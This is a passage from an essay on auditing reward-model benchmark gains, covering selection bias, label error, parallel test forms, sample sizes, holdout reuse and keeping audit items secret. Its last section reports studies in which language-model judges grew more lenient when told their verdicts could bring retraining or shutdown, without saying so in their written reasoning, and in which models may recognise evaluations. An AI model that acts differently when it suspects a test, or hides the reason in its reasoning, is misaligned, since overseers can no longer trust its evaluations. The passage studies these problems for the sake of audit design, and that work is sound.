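Researchers tend to check gains that already look suspicious. New York officials had admitted, before the audit trials began, that their results were misleading, and Wang tested Skywork's flagship because its scores seemed too good to be true. A large gap between two tests is also easier to publish than agreement between them.

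Inflated gains can look more common than they are if researchers check them more often than sound ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 large benchmark gains are badly inflated, and researchers check half of the inflated gains and a tenth of the sound ones. They would check 10 inflated gains and 8 sound ones, so a reader of their papers would think that 56% of large gains were badly inflated, when the true figure was 20%.

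Some selection instead hides inflation. Districts and states can refuse to take part, and those with the most inflation have the most reason to refuse. Developers can also keep their training data private. It is hard to say how much this offsets the first bias, but studies that did not pick suspicious cases have found smaller problems. Roelofs and colleagues included every Kaggle contest that met basic criteria for size and scoring. Reardon and colleagues used every state trend they could compare and found an average gap far smaller than Kentucky's. Nobody has similarly audited every new reward model release.

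### What to expect from a new reward model

No single transfer rate is justified for reward models. The school figures are not a suitable substitute, because NAEP differs from state tests in ways that have no equivalent for reward models. The shrinkage formula would be better, but it requires many past audits that used the same method.

The reward model comparisons suggest that between half and all of a gain of 8 points or more will transfer to new or reworded items that test the same abilities. This is a rough guess based on a handful of comparisons, nearly all involving Skywork's models or data. Much less is likely to transfer if the gain is an advantage on data from the same source as the training data. In the two comparisons of this kind, 17% and 3% of the lead remained on a third data set. Selection and chance could account for all of a gain of a point or two.

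Across the 24 earlier open reward models, each additional point on RewardBench is associated with about 1.9 more points on RewardBench 2, though individual scores typically differ from this trend by about 5 points. If these differences are independent and normally distributed, a reward model that leads another by 2 points on RewardBench has about a 70% chance of also leading on RewardBench 2, and one that leads by 5 points has about a 90% chance. Both figures are probably too high for the best models, whose order on RewardBench barely predicted their order on RewardBench 2. They also apply only to reward models released before RewardBench 2.

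## Building an audit evaluation for a reward model

RewardBench 2 served as an audit of older reward models, but it was designed as a benchmark. Wang's rewording test had only 154 questions. An auditor who builds a test specifically for auditing can make it larger, match it more closely to the benchmark and keep it secret. The procedure in this section checks whether a new reward model's gain over an older one on a public benchmark of preference pairs also appears on items that no developer has seen. The auditor could be a university group, a benchmark's maintainers or a separate team inside a company.

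### Stating the judgment and collecting items

The auditor first writes down what judgment the benchmark score should measure, before seeing any results. "Good at judging responses" is too vague to sample from, so the statement needs to specify the prompts, the responses and the standard. For example, the task might be to read a question that an English-speaking user asked a chatbot, compare two answers from current language models, and pick the one that a trained annotator with written instructions would prefer. The statement also sets the mix of subjects, which the auditor uses for both tests. If the benchmark leaves out a subject altogether, as RewardBench did with factual accuracy, the auditor should report that subject separately, because a weak result there shows a gap in the benchmark's coverage rather than inflation on the subjects it covers.

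The prompts have to be new. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used classifiers to sort prompts by quality and topic, then cut the roughly 3,000 candidates to 1,865 by hand. New prompts also mean the auditor doesn't have to prove contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ten detection methods on language models that had trained on benchmark questions and reports that reinforcement learning conceals the contamination.

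The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of prompts. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 reward models on 16 versions of a mathematics test, differing in their right and wrong solutions. They also had each reward model choose among up to 1,024 solutions and measured how far its scores drifted from actual correctness. The table shows how well five of the versions predicted that drift for one policy (r² is the share of variation explained).

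| Right solution | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one response in different styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |

The first version is RewardBench's own design for mathematics. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words), against 407 for the rewritten ones, so length alone helped to separate right from wrong. The results cover only mathematics, and the versions that best predicted drift were not the best at predicting how policies performed after PPO. Still, the results give an auditor good reason to draw responses from many models and to match right and wrong ones in length and layout. The audit should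 use the same number of responses per prompt as the benchmark, because changing that number changes scores by itself.

### Labels and label error

The people or programs that label the audit should not have labelled the benchmark or the reward models' training data. Malik and colleagues used a different method for each domain. For example, they used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, and in mathematics they took a majority vote and then checked every item by hand.

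Having two labellers judge each pair removes many errors. If each gets 10% of pairs wrong independently, they disagree on 18% of pairs. After the auditor drops those, about 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. Real labellers often make the same mistakes, especially if both are language models, so the true figure will be higher. Dropping disputed pairs also makes the audit easier, which the auditor has to correct for later.

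To measure the remaining error, the auditor asks experts to recheck a random sample without seeing the labels. If they overturn 10 labels out of 200, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. Wrong labels shrink gains in a predictable way:

observed gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

Here e is the share of wrong labels. On a mislabelled pair, a reward model that switches from the worse response to the better one appears to have got worse, so these pairs reduce the measured gain. With 10% wrong labels, a true gain of 8 points is measured as 6.4. If the benchmark's labels were perfect, the audit gain would be 1.6 points smaller than the benchmark gain even without any inflation.

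The formula assumes that label errors are independent of which model is right, so it cannot correct for labels that favour one model. GPT-4's labels in part of RewardBench can have this bias.

### The parallel form and altered items

The auditor then makes a parallel form of the benchmark, built the same way but with new items, as the 1991 researchers did with Test B. Comparing scores on the two tests can show whether the reward model memorised items, but not whether it learned the format, because both tests share it. The best source of new items is a set from the same pool that the benchmark's makers held back. Without one, the auditor has to repeat the original steps, which may be impossible if the language models that wrote the responses are no longer available.

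A third set consists of benchmark items with one predictable feature changed, like the audit items in New York. An auditor can find such features by training a very simple classifier on surface properties such as length, headings and punctuation. If the classifier picks the chosen response much more than half the time, the properties it relies on are worth changing. As in Wang's test, the auditor should remove the feature from both responses.

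This set has to be larger than Wang's, which had 154 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra drop of 5 points, Wang would have needed roughly 500 to 1,300.

### Equating on reference models

A one-point gain on the benchmark may correspond to more or less than one point on the audit. To find out how the gains compare, the auditor runs both tests on reference models, which are reward models that cannot have been exposed to either test or benefited from choices guided by benchmark scores. They serve the same purpose as the students in the two other districts in the 1991 study.

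Reward models that developers finished before the benchmark came out can serve as reference models, but they may be too weak to show how the tests behave at high scores. The auditor can train better ones on older preference data, varying the amount of data and the size of the base model to spread out their scores. The base models must also predate the benchmark, since newer ones may have been trained on its items. This requirement limits how strong the reference models can be.

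The auditor then fits a line through their scores:

audit score = a + b × benchmark score

If b is 0.75, a real gain of 8 points on the benchmark should produce a gain of 6 on the audit, so only an audit gain below 6 counts as a shortfall.

The reference models' scatter around the line also matters. If it is much larger than the choice of items would explain, the two tests measure partly different abilities, and a new model with an uninflated score could easily miss the line by several points. The 24 earlier models typically lay about 5 points from the line relating RewardBench to RewardBench 2. With that much scatter, the difference between two models' distances from the line has a standard error of about 7 points (√2 × 5), so a shortfall would have to reach about 14 points before it looked unusual. Those models were not clean references, but the calculation shows why an audit should stay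 close to the benchmark in content.

### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. The benchmark has 1,250 preference pairs, and the auditor has made a parallel form and an audit of the same size.

| Test | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| Parallel form | 80% | 87% | 7 points |
| Audit | 78% | 81% | 3 points |

Ten reference models, both weak and strong, all score about 2 points lower on the audit than on the benchmark. The slope b is therefore 1, and the shortfall is 8 − 3 = 5 points. The old model also lies on the reference models' line. This is worth checking because, if its benchmark score were already inflated, comparing gains would reveal only the inflation the new model added.

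The auditor chose the number of items before collecting them. Each pair has a value of +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average of these values. If exactly one model is right on 20% of pairs, the variance of a single value is 0.20 minus the square of the gain, and that square is small enough to ignore. The shortfall is the difference between two gains measured on separate items, so the two single-value variances add up to about 0.40.

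Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. With the variance of the shortfall in place of the variance of a single gain, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40 / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall if it really is 5 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that power in paired comparisons depends on the number of test items, the size of the difference, and how often the models agree. The table gives the number of items needed on each test, to the nearest 25.

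| Models disagree on | 5-point shortfall | 3-point shortfall | 2-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 625 | 1,750 | 3,925 |
| 20% of pairs | 1,250 | 3,500 | 7,850 |
| 30% of pairs | 1,875 | 5,225 | 11,775 |

Giving both models the same items reduces the number of items needed. If the auditor treated the four scores as independent, each test would need about 1,850 items instead of 1,250. The audit can also be smaller than the benchmark. If the benchmark is RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs, about 790 audit items would be enough.

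An auditor could easily use the variance of one gain instead of two and collect 625 items, half the number needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a similar mistake in comparing two models with accuracies of 65% and 60%. The comparison needs 1,028 questions, but three of five common formulas and calculators lead to 515 if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way.

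The formula also requires independent items. Pairs that share a prompt carry less information than the same number from separate prompts, and Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the 1,250 audit pairs came from about 310 prompts with four pairs each, and results within a prompt had a correlation of 0.3, they would give only as much precision as about 660 independent pairs.

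With 1,250 independent pairs on each test, the standard error of the shortfall is 1.8 points. Uncertainty about the slope raises it to about 1.9 if the reference models' benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the models scatter around the line no more than the choice of items would cause. The 95% interval for the shortfall is then about 1.3 to 8.7 points.

Label noise doesn't change the conclusion. If 5% of the labels on both tests are wrong, the true gains are 8.9 and 3.3 points and the shortfall is 5.6. If only the audit has these errors, the shortfall is 4.7. Audit errors could explain the whole shortfall only if 31% of the audit's labels were wrong. Noise on both tests does make a shortfall harder to detect, because it shrinks the measured shortfall but not the number of pairs on which the models disagree. With 10% wrong labels on both tests, a true shortfall of 5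 points is measured as 4, and detecting it takes about 1,960 items per test.

The parallel form divides the shortfall in two. The new model gained 1 point less on the parallel form than on the benchmark, which could reflect memorised items, a lucky choice among many versions of the model, or chance. It gained another 4 points less on the audit, probably because of something the benchmark and parallel form share, such as their format. Each difference has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the 4-point difference is just distinguishable from zero and the 1-point difference is not. If the gain on the parallel form had been 4 points instead of 7, memorised items or selection would have been the more likely cause. The altered items can help identify the shared feature. If the new model lost 6 points when the auditor removed the boxes around final answers, and the reference models lost only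 1, the boxes would be the most likely cause.

### Three verdicts

Before running the tests, the auditor sets a margin, which is the smallest shortfall that would matter to someone choosing a reward model. In the example it is 5 points. The verdict then depends on the 95% interval for the shortfall:

- Inflated, if the whole interval is above zero.
- Not inflated, if the interval reaches zero or below and its upper end is below the margin.
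- Undecided, if the interval includes zero and also reaches the margin.

In the example, the interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7, so the verdict is "inflated." If the new model had gained 7 points on the audit, the interval would have run from −2.7 to 4.7, and the verdict would have been "not inflated." With a gain of 5.5 points, the verdict would have been "undecided." If the reference models' results vary widely, the auditor should widen the interval to match before applying the rule.

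The next table shows how often an audit with 1,250 items per test would reach each verdict, leaving aside uncertainty about the slope.

| True shortfall | Inflated | Undecided | Not inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 17.5% | 80% |
| 2.5 points | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 5 points | 80% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

Without the third verdict, an auditor with too few items to detect a shortfall would declare the model sound. Published comparisons are often too small. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models and found that 11 had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power.

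A barely significant result also calls for some caution. One of Kotawala's examples has a p-value of 0.049 but only about half the questions needed for 80% power. If the true difference were equal to the observed one, a repeat of the same size would reach significance about half the time. The auditor should therefore publish the interval with the verdict and check borderline cases with a second batch of items. An auditor who tests many models also needs a stricter significance level to limit false alarms, and could eventually shrink each new estimate towards the average, as in the predictions of NAEP gains.

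### How feedback uses up a test set

All these calculations assume that the audit items had no influence on the new model. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how misleading results can be when this assumption fails. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (examples kept back for testing), each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for features that seemed to predict the label in the training set, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the holdout set, and built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier's accuracy on the same holdout set was over 63%.

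A reward model developer would do much the same by adding training data sources one at a time and keeping those that raised the audit score. The developer could do this without seeing any of the audit items.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, run by an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The algorithm stops when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, a threshold of 4 percentage points prevented the overfitting.

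For a reward model audit, the benchmark would take the place of the training set. If the audit agreed with the benchmark, developers would learn only that it agreed. But the formal guarantee requires far more items than most audits will have. To keep 20 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula gives about 2,400 items multiplied by an unspecified constant.

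Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competitions, restricts feedback in another way. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If a developer starts at 75% and the margin is 2 points, the Ladder can publish at most 12 further scores, however many models the developer submits. Small chance improvements stay hidden, so the developer can't build on them. Blum and Hardt tried the majority-vote attack with random answer sheets on 4,000 hidden labels. The resulting score was strongly inflated under Kaggle's usual system, which reports every score, but only slightly too high under the Ladder. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, so honest contestants would have lost little.

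Contestants can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so auditing a developer with ten accounts would take about ten times as many items. An auditor should count everyone who shares results as one developer.

An audit can release even less than the Ladder does. An argument that Dwork and colleagues use shows how much this helps. If a developer has received nine answers, each with three possible values, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible histories and at most that many different models that the developer might submit next. A guarantee that covers all of them also covers the one that arrives. With 1,250 items, these are the worst-case errors in a model's audit accuracy, at 95% confidence:

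| What the developer learned beforehand | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 points |
| Nine verdicts (inflated, not inflated or undecided) | 7.4 points |
| Nine exact scores | 16.5 points |

Actual errors would usually be much smaller, since developers don't try to exploit the audit as fully as they can. But even nine one-word answers nearly double the error the auditor has to allow for.

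### Holding, using and retiring the items

An auditor who neither builds nor sells reward models should hold the test items and run the tests on their own computers. This is simple when a reward model's weights are public. If the model is available only through its developer's servers, the auditor has to send the items there and should then treat them as exposed. Using a separate batch of items for such models would protect the rest.

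An audit can be high-stakes even if its data is secret. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* recommends reward model benchmarks with closed data, similar to Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard. Closed data would make memorising the answers much harder, but a leaderboard still gives developers a reason to chase its scores. The holder of an audit should never release results for individual items while a batch is in use. Developers should get at most a verdict, preferably only after the batch is retired.

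Each batch needs a usage limit set in advance. A reasonable rule would allow one test per developer and ten tests in total. A team that wants to check its progress during training should make its own validation set instead of using the audit.

The holder should retire a batch when it reaches the limit, and immediately if any items leak or a developer uses a result to choose training data, approve a release or advertise a model. The holder should also retire a batch once the best models get nearly everything right. Testing the reference models on both the old batch and its replacement puts the two on the same scale. If recent reward models do better on the old batch than on the new one and the reference models don't, some of the old items have probably leaked.

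### Cost, secrecy and consequences

An audit of this size is expensive compared with downloading a benchmark. If each pair gets three labels and each label takes six minutes, labelling the 2,500 new pairs in the example would take 750 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is $30,000, not including the cost of writing software or training reference models. Ten reward models can share a batch, which reduces the labelling cost to $3,000 per model. Auditing only large gains also saves money, since detecting a 2-point shortfall takes more than six times as many items as detecting a 5-point one. Training policies with both reward models is another way to check a gain, but it needs repeated runs and gives less information about the benchmark score.

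Secret items prevent outsiders from checking the auditor's work. Phelps made this complaint about the 1991 study, but an auditor of reward models can do more to address it. Before the first test, the holder can publish the instructions for collecting and labelling items, a few examples, and a cryptographic hash of the full set, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered an item. When the holder retires the batch, it publishes all the items and results. Anyone can then confirm that the items match the hash and rerun the models whose weights are available. Until then, outsiders have to trust the holder or commission a second audit from someone else.

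The hardest objection to answer is that an audit becomes high-stakes as soon as people care about it. A developer could lose customers if the audit publicly labeled its model's score inflated, so developers would start preparing for the audit as they did for the benchmark. The holder can reduce the stakes by publishing only an average across many reward models, as NAEP reports on states without scoring individual schools. Buyers would then know how far to trust the benchmark in general, but not whether to trust a particular model.

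If the audit does name models, it has to rely on new items for protection, because developers who want to score well can't train on questions that nobody has written yet. But they can learn patterns in the audit, such as where its prompts come from or what kinds of errors its wrong answers contain. The auditor should change these between batches and still expect some inflation. Developers have the same incentive to score well on a company's internal audit if managers use it to decide which model to release, and the company then needs another audit to check the first.

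### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Unlike classifiers, reward models that write out their reasoning may react to signs that they are being tested. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three language models judged whether 1,520 responses were safe. They then repeated the task with an added sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the responses, such as retraining, shutdown or release to millions of users.

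The judges generally became more lenient. The largest shift in 72 comparisons came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which flagged 23.3% of subtly harmful responses instead of 33.1%. Part of this shift may be chance, because it is the most extreme result and the model's answers vary randomly from run to run. But another judge, which ran without random variation, also shifted by up to 6 points on the same kind of response. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any of 4,560 judgments.

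These judges were told about the stakes outright, whereas an audit wouldn't mention them. A reasoning reward model might still recognise a test from its style, even if its written reasoning never mentions this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), about 97% of the Qwen models' responses to a factual test showed no sign of awareness that it was a test, but the models may have detected more than they wrote down.

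The auditor can test directly whether the reward model recognizes an evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests whether language models can distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. An auditor could similarly mix audit items with everyday preference pairs and ask the reward model to identify the audit items. If it can, the items need to look more like ordinary use. The auditor can also present the same pairs twice, once in the reward model's training format and once with a line naming the public benchmark, and compare its accuracy. Because the written verdicts vary, each pair needs several runs. In a 198-question example from Miller, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

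If the reward model judges more carefully only when it recognises the benchmark, its benchmark score overstates its ordinary performance, and the audit will correctly show a shortfall. If it recognises both tests and takes extra care on both, its gains on the two will match and the audit will miss the problem. To catch that, the auditor would have to collect verdicts that the reward model gave during real training runs and have people label the pairs it judged.
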